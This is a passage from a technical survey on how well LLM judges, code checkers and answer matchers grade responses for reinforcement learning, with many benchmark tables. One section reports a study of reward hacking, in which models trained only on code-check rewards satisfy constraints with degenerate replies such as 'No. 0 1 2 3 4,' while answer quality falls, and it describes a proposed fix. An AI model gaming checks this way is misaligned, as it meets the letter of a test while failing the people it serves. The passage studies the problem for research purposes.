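He, Shan and colleagues (2026) show in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* how this can make a judge look better than people. They reanalysed three software engineering datasets using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle ordered ratings and more than two raters. In one dataset, six people rated 400 commit messages (the short notes programmers attach to code changes) on how well each explained the reason for the change.

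On the half of the messages where people disagreed most, the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40, and GPT-4's agreement with their median rating was 0.63. This comparison favoured GPT-4, because a median is steadier than any one person's rating. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, which was not statistically significantly different from GPT-4's.

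Comparing a judge with people only on disputed items creates another distortion. Picking items because two raters disagree guarantees that those raters look unreliable, so almost any third rater will seem better. In a dataset of code summaries with three human ratings each, GPT-4-turbo beat the human baseline by 0.43 on the summaries whose content people disagreed about most. But when He and colleagues put one of the human raters in the judge's place and used the other two to decide which summaries were disputed, the human led by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30, respectively, on those same items.

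With the fairer baseline, the best judge from each original study scored below people overall on all three datasets, although the difference on code readability was not significant. The judges' errors on summaries that all three people rated the same for content are more worrying for training, because unclear cases can't explain them. On these summaries, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the people was only 0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 ranged from 0.52 to 0.68.

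He and colleagues propose *human-ceiling agreement*, a single measure on which random scoring gets 0 and agreement at the human level gets 1. It gives most weight to items on which people agree, so an item rated 5, 5 and 5 counts heavily, while one rated 1, 3 and 5 has no weight. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 0.79, when judging how well commit messages described the change. QwQ-32B, an older open model, scored highest when judging how well they explained the reason for the change, with 0.91 against 0.76 for Opus.

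A developer with only two annotators can make the same mistake with the baseline. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, two physicians labelled the same items, and their macro-F1 against each other was 0.756. Against the adjudicated labels, they scored 0.858 and 0.898. The benchmark uses 0.756 as the baseline for judges but scores the judges against the adjudicated labels, so the baseline is too low. Either of the higher figures would be too high, because both physicians' labels went into the adjudication. A third physician whose labels weren't used in the adjudication would give a fairer baseline.

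### Experts in professional fields

People can agree closely on specialist work if the criteria are specific enough. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had 38 specialists write tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Each specialist also wrote the criteria for their own tasks and marked three models' responses, spending 10 to 20 hours per task. One criterion asks whether a report on a vaccine fund mentions that breaching its liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. Two other experts in the same field re-marked 1,127 of the verdicts, and agreement among the experts was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), which also checks reports for specific pieces of knowledge, PhD-level annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.841 without seeing each other's labels or the judges' verdicts.

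Judges don't come close to this on ProfBench. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) compared four judges with the expert labels on more than 3,400 verdicts. With the same prompt, GPT-5 mini reached a kappa of 0.581, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.580, GPT-5.2 0.560 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.556. Chance variation was not the main cause of the errors, since GPT-5 mini's verdicts over eight runs agreed with each other on 97.2% of criteria.

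On a subset of 367 criteria, people without the relevant training agreed with the experts 64.0% of the time (kappa 0.281), while the judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with them 72.5% of the time (kappa 0.455). On specialist material, reference labels from generalists could therefore be worse than the judge verdicts they are meant to check.

Experts agree much less in medicine. HealthBench includes 60,896 grades from physicians on whether responses meet 34 general criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on a sample of these grades and got a macro-F1 of 0.707, close to the 0.709 in the original HealthBench study. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.672 for physicians. Both were scored against individual physicians' labels, so pooling doesn't explain the judge's higher score. The judge predicts a physician's verdict slightly better than another physician does,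 but physicians' limited agreement makes that a low standard.

Two judges with similar macro-F1 can also give quite different rewards. When Gemma graded gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench, the overall score was 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1 as the grader, and the score on the hard subset was 11.6 points higher.

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), a study of a medical assistant for midwives in Zanzibar, reports the two recalls that IF-RewardBench lacks. Five judges marked 6,853 items with HealthBench labels. The table covers the items on which the physicians agreed, and its last column is the average of the previous two.

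| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | Error-detection recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 70.5% |
| Nemotron 253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 76.0% |
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

The judges' ranking by accuracy is the exact reverse of their ranking by error-detection recall. Llama 4 Maverick has the highest accuracy but misses more than half of the unmet criteria. GPT-5 catches the most unmet criteria, but about two thirds of its flags are on criteria the physicians marked as met. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b because its overall pass rate was closest to the physicians' and because anyone can run it to reproduce the scores.

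GPT-5 may seem strict partly because physicians are generous. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of online consultations in China, GPT-5 agreed with physicians more closely on criteria for behaviour to avoid (0.920) than on criteria for content to include (0.768), measured by a coefficient that is less sensitive to class imbalance than kappa. The study suggests that physicians give credit for content more readily than GPT-5. If so, some of GPT-5's false rejections come from applying a stricter standard, and a developer would have to decide which standard the policy should learn.

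A judge's score also depends on which physicians supply the labels. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared its own judge model with two independent groups of physicians on the same 82,500 verdicts. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other. Only the labels changed, but a difference of that size between two judges could look like a real improvement.

Agreement also varies by task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini with physicians on five clinical tasks. Claude agreed with physicians on 91% of scores for emergency-room cases, slightly more than the 88% agreement among physicians. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians on only 28–30% of scores, while Gemini reached 68%. No model matched the agreement among physicians on all five tasks, so a judge that passes a test on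 one clinical task still needs testing against new labels on another.

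## Comparing judges with code on hard constraints

A developer can compare an LLM judge with a program, as well as with people, on hard constraints such as a 200-word limit. Whether an answer meets that limit is less open to dispute than whether it is thorough enough, which physicians can disagree about.

### Code, judges and experts on the same responses

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Precision over Diversity*, made this comparison on 200 instructions. Half had hard constraints and came from the IFEval benchmark, and half had soft constraints and came from another benchmark, CFBench. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote the responses. Three experts labelled them, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. The experts agreed very closely on hard constraints (Fleiss' kappa of 0.91) and a little less closely on soft ones (0.78).

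Each judge marked the responses twice, once with all of an instruction's constraints in a single call and once with a separate call for each constraint. "Caught" in the table means error-detection recall.

| Checker | Calls | Hard: precision | Hard: caught | Soft: precision | Soft: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | – | 96.0% | 81.2% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | single | 86.0% | 65.7% | 86.3% | 63.8% |
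| Gemini 2.5 Pro | separate | 85.8% | 69.2% | 88.7% | 74.5% |
| QwQ-32B | single | 80.7% | 44.1% | 78.2% | 33.1% |
| QwQ-32B | separate | 83.8% | 61.7% | 83.9% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | single | 76.5% | 30.6% | 74.5% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | separate | 82.6% | 59.3% | 83.5% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | single | 71.5% | 9.2% | 71.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | separate | 74.5% | 29.6% | 75.8% | 39.3% |

Code beat every judge on hard constraints. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro with separate calls, caught a share of violations 12 percentage points lower than code did. This half of the test had only 100 instructions, so a handful of responses could account for that gap. The 50-point gap between code and Qwen3-32B with a single call is much harder to attribute to chance.

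Separate calls nearly doubled the share of hard violations that Qwen3-32B caught and more than tripled it for Qwen2.5-32B, but Gemini gained only 3.5 points. A developer with an open judge can therefore recover much of the loss by making more calls. When Zeng and colleagues added a second constraint to instructions that had a single soft one, error-detection recall fell by 5.6 points and precision by 2.5.

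The figures in the precision columns may be accuracy instead. Zeng and colleagues also describe the rule checker's 96% as its rate of agreement with the experts, which is accuracy, and the other figures fit that reading better. If they were precision, about 30% of the responses probably contained a violation, based on Qwen2.5-32B's 71.5% and assuming that it passed nearly all the good responses. A checker that missed 18.8% of those violations couldn't have a precision much above 93%, which is below the reported 96%. If the figures are accuracy, at most 21% of the responses contained a violation, and a judge that passed everything would score at least 79%, more than Qwen3-32B scored with a single call. Either way, the share of violations caught is a safer basis for comparison.

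The rule checker also missed nearly one in five of the violations that the experts flagged. The experts may have interpreted some constraints more broadly than the code tests them, or they may have made mistakes.

### VERIF's test with pairs of responses

An earlier result, from June 2025, made judges look much worse. Before training with VERIF, Peng and colleagues tested possible graders on 444 pairs of responses from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025). In each pair, one response met every constraint and the other broke at least one. The table shows how often each method picked the better response.

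| Method | Only hard constraints broken | Only soft constraints broken | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Many of these scores look worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss, probably because of ties. VERIF gives each response a pass or a fail, so a judge that passes both responses hasn't picked either. Peng and colleagues don't say how they scored such pairs, but counting them as failures would explain the numbers. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, where LLMs had to choose between the same pairs directly, most beat chance. GPT-4o was right on about 61% of them and o3-mini on about 70%.

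If ties did count as failures, a judge got a pair right only when it passed the good response and failed the bad one. If QwQ-32B passes 93% of good responses, it would need to catch about 34% of the violations to score 31.5%, since 0.93 × 0.34 is about 0.315. Qwen2.5-72B would need to catch about 21%. On IF-RewardBench, the method used above to estimate Gemini-3-Pro's recall gives similar figures of about 36% for QwQ-32B and about 17% for Qwen2.5-72B.

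Breaking each tie with a coin toss would raise QwQ-32B's score on hard constraints to about 63% and code's to about 80%, narrowing code's lead from 29 points to 17.

Label errors may also have lowered the scores for code. Wen and colleagues list GPT-4o as the annotator of these pairs, so a program that counted correctly could have been marked wrong where GPT-4o had miscounted.

Peng and colleagues also broke down the results by type of constraint:

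| Method | Keyword | Length | Format | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code | 76% | 53% | 39% | 8% | 18% |
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 29% | 29% | 31% | 73% |

They conclude that LLMs are particularly poor at keyword and length constraints, and suggest that weak counting is the cause. But QwQ-32B did about as badly on content constraints, which seldom require counting, and much better only on style. Weak counting may explain some of its misses on length, but a general tendency to pass responses would explain the low scores on all four types.

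Code scored only 39% on format. Some format requirements, such as a hierarchical structure, are difficult to check with a short script. Peng and colleagues therefore count format as a soft constraint in their training data statistics, although they list it as a hard one in their method.

### Why judges miscount

A language model reads text as *tokens*, chunks that it handles as single units. A common word is often one token, a rare word may take several, and punctuation usually has its own tokens. The model can't directly read the letters inside a token. To find the e's in "tree", which the fox example in the opening section forbade, it has to rely on what it has learned about the word's spelling. Words are easier to pick out than letters, but the input doesn't number them, so the model still has to count them.

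Suppose an instruction sets a limit of 20 words and the response is: "Solar panels turn sunlight into electricity. Each panel contains many small cells, and every single cell produces a weak electric current." The appendix to VERIF includes a checker for an 800-word limit, and its working part is one line:

`return len(response.split()) <= 800`

With 20 instead of 800, the program splits the text at each space, counts 21 pieces, compares that count with 20 and returns a fail.

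A judge that answers straight away has to estimate the word count. Two ordinary sentences look about right for 20 words, so it could easily pass the response. A judge that reasons first can number each word and count 21, which works well for short texts. At 800 words, the numbered list is longer than the response, and a model that makes a mistake on one word in a thousand has a 45% chance of numbering them all correctly.

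The exact count matters only near the limit. A judge can tell without counting that a 1,500-word response exceeds an 800-word limit, but it has to count to tell that an 812-word response does. A policy in training produces many responses near the limit.

Judges assess constraints in general better when they reason before giving a verdict. When Wen and colleagues switched reasoning off, the rank correlation with human labels fell from 0.422 to 0.284 for GLM-4.6 and from 0.285 to 0.253 for Qwen3-32B.

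### Results by type of constraint

In IF-RewardBench, the March 2026 benchmark with mostly human labels, LLM judges generally did better on numerical and format constraints than on style constraints and "situation" constraints, which depend on social context. This suggests that counting is not their main weakness.

Wen and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

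It is 1 when every verdict matches its label and about 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the labels. This makes it fairer than accuracy for comparing types of constraint, since responses break some types much more often than others.

Newer judges explain part of the difference from VERIF. Peng and colleagues tested QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, whose F1 scores on violations in IF-RewardBench are 0.455 and 0.251, compared with 0.681 for Gemini-3-Pro. But the age of the judges can't be the whole explanation, because QwQ-32B itself caught a larger share of hard violations than soft ones in Zeng and colleagues' test, both with a single call and with separate calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on hard constraints with a single call but better on soft constraints with separate calls, so which type is easier for a judge isn't very stable.

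The standard of comparison matters more. VERIF compared judges with code, while IF-RewardBench compared a judge's results on one type of constraint with its results on another, and with people's results. A judge can be better at word limits than at tone, and close to a person on word limits, but still far less accurate than a program. People miscount too. Where an instruction came with a checking script, IF-RewardBench took the label from the script, so a person who miscounted would have lost points just as a judge would.

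On hard constraints, the remaining gap is mainly between judges and code. Wen and colleagues found the largest gap on style and situation constraints, where it is between judges and people.

The two benchmarks do conflict on style, which was QwQ-32B's best constraint type in VERIF's test and one of the worst for judges in IF-RewardBench. GPT-4o helped label VERIF's pairs, which may be why, since another LLM's judgments of what is formal or friendly could match GPT-4o's more closely than people's would. Style is also a matter of degree, so a yes/no label may fit it badly.

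Judges also had more trouble when an instruction's constraints formed a sequence or depended on a condition than when they were simply listed together. Conditional constraints are harder to check with code, too. For the instruction "use five bullet points if the customer sounds upset", a program can count the bullet points, but something else has to decide whether the customer sounds upset.

### Dividing constraints between code and a judge

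To test how much this division matters in training, Peng and colleagues trained the same policy, Tülu 3 SFT, with five different rewards. The benchmarks IFEval and Multi-IF test only hard constraints, with Multi-IF doing so over several turns of conversation, while CFBench mixes hard and soft ones.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4% | 40.3% | 32.0% |
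| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5% | 54.0% | 42.0% |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7% | 51.2% | 41.0% |
| QwQ-32B for soft, hard ignored | 76.2% | 52.0% | 39.0% |
| Code for hard, soft ignored | 74.7% | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9% | 48.5% | 38.0% |

The full method scored highest on all three benchmarks. Replacing code with QwQ-32B lowered scores by only 2.8 points on IFEval and Multi-IF and one point on CFBench, even though QwQ-32B had picked the better response about half as often as code in the pair test. A judge that catches a third of violations still gives compliant responses a higher average reward, so it still trains the model toward compliance, but with a weaker signal.

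Ignoring the soft constraints hurt performance more. The policy trained with code checks alone scored 32.0% on CFBench, the same as before training. Using the weaker judge for soft constraints also lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points, even though IFEval has no soft constraints and code still checked the hard ones. Bad verdicts on soft constraints may have outweighed some of the good verdicts on hard ones, but ordinary variation between training runs could also have contributed.

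The smaller differences in the table are not very reliable. Peng and colleagues used IFEval to choose which version of each policy to keep, which tends to inflate scores on that benchmark. The preprint also gives different CFBench scores for the same comparison, with the policy that ignored hard constraints one point ahead of the full method. Still, *Instructions are all you need* (2025) also supports keeping the code checks. Removing the rule-based part of the reward in that study lowered benchmark scores by 1.7 to 6.9 points.

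Zeng and colleagues trained on VERIF's data too and came to a different conclusion, that training on hard constraints alone works at least as well as training on the mixture. Averaged over five benchmarks, their four policies scored as follows:

| Policy | Hard only | Soft only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9% | 55.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.7% | 62.4% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.4% | 61.5% | 62.0% |
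| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.5% | 44.1% | 46.7% |

Training on hard constraints alone beat training on soft constraints alone every time. It did about as well as training on the mixture, scoring higher twice and lower twice, always by less than a point. This is surprising because hard constraints made up less than a quarter of the data, and Peng and colleagues had found code alone to be the worst choice.

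Two differences in the rewards may explain the conflict. Zeng and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the judge, which caught only 20.9% of soft violations with a single call, compared with 33.1% for QwQ-32B. They also gave a reward only when a response met every constraint, whereas VERIF averages the hard and soft scores. Under the all-or-nothing rule, one false rejection by the judge removes the credit for every constraint that code correctly marked as met. The starting policies also differed, and neither study separates these causes.

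Zeng and colleagues then tried a compromise, dropping prompts on which the policy never earned a reward in a short trial and keeping at most one soft constraint per prompt. This raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 57.3% with the original mixture to 64.8%. Dropping the prompts alone raised it to 62.7%, so limiting the soft constraints added only about two points. The reduced mixture also cut the time for a training step of the 32-billion-parameter policy from 19.6 minutes to 8.2, compared with 6.5 for hard constraints alone.

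### Judges that write and run code

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng and colleagues built a grader, RewardAgent, that writes its own checkers, so a developer doesn't have to write every one by hand. An LLM extracts the hard constraints from the instruction and writes a short Python program to check each one. The grader runs the programs, and if one crashes, it sends the error message back to the LLM for a correction. Each program returns 0 or 1. The grader adds the average of these results to the score from a conventional reward model, along with the result of a factual check if the question needs one.

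Using GPT-4o mini, RewardAgent chose the better response in 75.5% of the 444 pairs. Without the component that writes and runs code, it chose correctly in 60.4%. GPT-4o mini on its own, without tools, chose correctly in about 56%.

The benefit depended on how many constraints the worse response had broken:

| Grader | One broken | Two broken | Three or more broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, direct choice | 51.9% | 59.4% | 70.2% |
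| GPT-4o, direct choice | 54.4% | 66.2% | 85.1% |
| o3-mini, direct choice | 64.6% | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini | 78.0% | 69.2% | 78.7% |

When the worse response broke several constraints, GPT-4o and o3-mini did better than RewardAgent without running any code. When it broke only one, GPT-4o was barely better than chance, and RewardAgent scored more than 13 points higher than o3-mini. Catching single violations matters most as a policy improves, so code should become more useful later in training.

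RewardAgent writes its programs while it grades. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had a model write the checkers once, before training, and reused them for every response to the same prompt. This guarantees that all the responses in a group face the same test, and it gives a developer the chance to inspect the code. Their reward combines three scores between 0 and 1:

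$$R=\frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

Here $s_r$ is an LLM judge's score on a rubric, $s_c$ is the share of code checks that pass, $s_g$ is the judge's score for the whole response, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of $s_g$. If a prompt has no hard constraints, the formula leaves out $s_c$.

The test set has 160 instructions whose constraints code can check. Each has four responses, only one of them correct, so guessing would score 25%. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 34.4% as a plain judge and 53.8% with the combined reward. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a newer model, went from 61.8% to 71.0%, a smaller gain but still about 15 of the 160 instructions. Some of the gain may come from the rubrics, which GPT-5 wrote, rather than from the code.

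Even when the code checks are perfectly accurate, high scores on the other components can offset failed constraints in an average like this one. With $\alpha$ set to 1, a polished response that scores 0.9 on the rubric and 0.9 overall but passes only half of its code checks gets a reward of (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3, or 0.77. A plainer response that passes every check but scores 0.7 on the rubric and 0.6 overall gets the same reward, so the reward would not favor the response that obeys the constraints. A developer who regards hard constraints as essential could give the code score more weight, or multiply by it instead of averaging it in.

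### Checkers that test less than the instruction means

A program can run without errors and still test the wrong thing. When Peng and colleagues had a model write VERIF's checkers, they gave it some examples to follow. One is for the constraint that the word "huge" should appear three times:

`return len(re.findall(r'huge', response, re.IGNORECASE)) == 3`

This line counts the letters h-u-g-e wherever they occur, including in "hugely". A response with "huge" twice and "hugely" once would pass, and one with "huge" three times and "hugely" once would fail. The word counter treats anything between two spaces as a word, so it counts twelve extra words in a list with twelve hyphen bullets. Peng and colleagues checked their generated scripts by hand and found almost no errors, but mistakes like these are easy to overlook when reading code, so running a checker on a few awkward responses is a better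 test.

Such mistakes are at least easy to fix, and a fix applies to every later response. A harder problem is that code covers a limited range of constraints, and a policy may learn those without getting better at following instructions in general. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found that most models "strongly overfit on a small set of verifiable constraints". They built IFBench, a benchmark of unfamiliar constraints, which shares only its name with VERIF's 444 pairs. Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on hard constraints. Its score rose by 8.3 points on IFEval but by only 2.7 points on the newer IFBench.

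A constraint checker also doesn't test whether the response answers the request. In one example from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (October 2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a request without constraints with a good explanation, which three LLM judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the same request required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The judges rated this reply 2.00, but the checker gave it full credit because it contains five numbers.

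Training can make such responses more common. The same study trained small models in five set-ups, with code checks as the only reward. On average, the models satisfied the constraints on 27.0% of IFBench prompts before training and 44.9% afterwards, but the quality of their answers, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. On prompts where a model failed the checks before training and passed them afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points. The study also compared three pairs of public Olmo 3 versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers, although the reinforcement learning also included other tasks.

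The code in these runs gave correct verdicts on the constraints, but the problem came from using those verdicts as the whole reward. An LLM judge could check whether the response answers the request, but this would require running another model throughout training. CALIF, the method proposed in the study, needs less compute and uses the policy as it was before training.

CALIF has this original policy write two answers to each prompt, one with the constraints and one without. It measures how probable each answer is given the request alone, averaged over tokens, as a rough sign of whether the text fits the request. During training, a response gets a bonus of 0.1 if it passes at least one code check and its probability falls between those of the two answers. A response below that range keeps its ordinary code reward, and one above it gets zero, because policies rewarded simply for probable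 text learn to repeat phrases.

With CALIF, average quality stayed at 4.59, but the share of prompts with satisfied constraints rose only to 34.6%, a gain less than half as large as that from code checks alone. On three other benchmarks that grade responses against rubrics, the CALIF policies beat their starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the policies trained on code checks alone did so in 14.

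## Comparing judges with answer matchers and unit tests

The usual rule checkers for mathematics and programming are *answer matchers*, which compare the final answer with a reference, and *unit tests*, which run a program on chosen inputs. Answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while unit tests mostly err by accepting incorrect programs, so the case for using an LLM judge depends on which it would replace.

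### How an answer matcher works

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes answer matching in three steps: extracting the answer, normalising it and comparing it with the reference. Suppose the reference is 1/2 and a response ends with `\boxed{0.5}`. `\boxed` is a command in LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting formulas, and many training prompts ask for the final answer inside a box. The matcher extracts "0.5" from the box. If the box is missing, some matchers find nothing, and a correct response earns no reward.

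The matcher then normalises both answers by removing dollar signs, spaces and final full stops, and replacing variant commands with a standard form. Finally, it tests whether the two are equivalent. The simplest test compares the characters and would reject "0.5". A numerical test converts both answers to decimals and accepts a difference below some tolerance. A symbolic test uses an algebra library to subtract one answer from the other and check whether the result simplifies to zero. Both the numerical and symbolic tests would accept "0.5".

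A matcher can reject a correct answer at any step. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a checker that rejects 12/36 when the reference is 1/3. Matchers can also fail to equate "3 hours" with "180 minutes", and the algebra library can't parse an answer in words, such as "one half". *Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes a matcher that failed to recognise two infinite products as identical because one used *n* as its index and the other used *m*. Matchers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, because a correct answer can be written in many ways and a wrong one seldom equals the reference by accident.

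Many of these failures are trivial. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a full stop, and tested four matchers on them. The matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of the four were Hugging Face's math-verify with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the cases. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of math-verify's failures with the default settings. Real responses don't contain these variations at the same rates, so 53.8% isn't an estimate of recall in training. But these failures are a good reason to test a matcher on its own reference answers, with and without a full stop, before using it.

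Matchers can also accept wrong answers. One of the four allowed a relative error of 0.01%, which an off-by-one answer exceeds only when the reference is below 10,000. The matcher rejected every off-by-one answer below that threshold and accepted every one it evaluated above it.

### Judges and matchers on the same mathematics answers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared three matchers with ten LLM judges. They used answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to problems from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, which agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 1,000 (kappa of 0.93).

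All three matchers had a precision of at least 0.99. Averaged over the four datasets, recall was 0.86 for a simple string matcher, 0.92 for a matcher from the Qwen developers and 0.93 for math-verify. Gupta and Joshi's survey takes its range of 0.86 to 0.93 from these averages. On general-science questions, recall fell to 0.35, 0.58 and 0.47 respectively, while precision stayed at 0.98 or higher. Recall was also lower for stronger policies, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

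Six of the judges were prompted general-purpose models from the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, and four were models trained to check answers. None had more than 7 billion parameters. The table gives some of the judges' averages over the four datasets. The last two columns cover only the answers that math-verify had rejected.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Precision on rejected answers | Recall on rejected answers |
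|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 99.5% | 92.9% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 97.9% | 93.4% | 66% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2% | 92.6% | 84% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 97.5% | 76.1% | 68% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98.4% | 92.1% | 79% | 59% |
| xVerify-3B (trained) | 99.3% | 95.2% | 90% | 78% |
| general-verifier (trained) | 99.1% | 97.2% | 90% | 86% |

Across all the answers, the general judges did no better than math-verify. Most had about the same recall and slightly lower precision, and the smaller DeepSeek model rejected nearly a quarter of the correct answers, which Huang and colleagues attributed to overthinking easy cases. The general judges recognised about half of the correct answers that math-verify had missed, so their mistakes were partly different. The trained judges did better, but they also saw the original question, while the general judges saw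 only the two answers. Without the question, it can be hard to tell whether "45" means the same as π/4.

Gupta and Joshi, citing Cai and colleagues, report that an LLM verifier was much less accurate than a rule checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule checker passed no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while the LLM verifier passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Balanced accuracy was 94.8% for the rule checker and 75.1% for the LLM verifier.

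With these error rates, the share of the judge's passes that are correct depends heavily on how often the policy is right. If the policy solves 80% of the problems, about 91% of the judge's passes are correct. If it solves 20%, only about 38% are, so most of the reward goes to wrong answers. The rule checker's passes are correct in both cases.

But 33.6% is probably not typical of judges that have a reference answer. About 17% of the rejected answers in Huang and colleagues' test were correct, since a coin toss on them had an average precision of 0.17. Together with the figures in the table, this implies that the general judges accepted only about 2–6% of the wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi don't name the LLM verifier in the MATH-500 measurement, and a weak model or a poor prompt could explain much of the difference.

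### Answers that are hard to match

Judges should be most useful where correct answers take many forms. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) built HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems with such answers. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) collected 750 responses to these problems from three models and tested several verifiers on the responses. AceMath-7B-RM in the table scores each response, so its errors depend on the cut-off for a pass. The last column is calculated from the recall and the false-pass rate.

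| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matcher from the verl training library | 97.5% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 54.9% |
| math-verify, verl's version | 100% | 68.4% | 0.0% | 84.2% |
| math-verify, used directly | 96.1% | 38.6% | 1.6% | 68.5% |
| general-verifier | 89.3% | 49.5% | 6.3% | 71.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, cut-off of 1 | 67.7% | 91.7% | 46.4% | 72.7% |
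| AceMath-7B-RM, cut-off of 7 | 78.5% | 62.4% | 18.1% | 72.2% |

The best verifier in this test was a matcher. Math-verify's recall differed by 30 points between two setups, more than the gap between either setup and the trained judge. General-verifier recognised only half of the correct answers here, compared with 97% in Huang and colleagues' test. A judge that does well on ordinary answers may therefore be little help with the answers a developer needs it for.

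*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of answers. It pairs each of 1,000 questions on mathematics, logic and general reasoning with one correct and one incorrect response, labelled by at least two people. It scores verifiers by accuracy, which equals balanced accuracy here because half the responses are correct.

| Verifier | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | All |
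|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 83.6% | 72.0% | 19.4% | 8.6% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8% | 63.6% | 56.8% | 57.6% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.8% | 89.8% | 95.8% | 90.0% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 94.0% | 99.0% | 92.6% | 95.8% |

The capable judges scored highest on every type of answer, including numbers. Math-verify's scores on multiple choice and text are strangely low, because a matcher that rejected everything would get 50%. Most likely, math-verify often gave no verdict, and the scoring counted this as an error even when the response was wrong. A training run would normally give a response with no verdict no reward, which is the right result for a wrong answer. So the table probably exaggerates how badly math-verify would work as a reward, although math-verify would still be useless for answers in words.

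Yan and colleagues also made a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five LLM judges had split three to two. People found that 709 of the responses were wrong, an imbalance the researchers attribute to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, at 72.6%. Rejecting every response would have scored 70.9%, and only four of the 17 judges beat that. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish judges that caught errors from judges that were simply strict.

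Principia VerifyBench, from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (March 2026), tests verifiers on equations, matrices, piecewise functions and other complex answers. Its developers sampled 200 answers on which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, half accepted only by math-verify and half only by o3. Two people labelled each answer, and the 168 on which they agreed form the benchmark. o3 was right on 94% of these, and math-verify on the other 6%.

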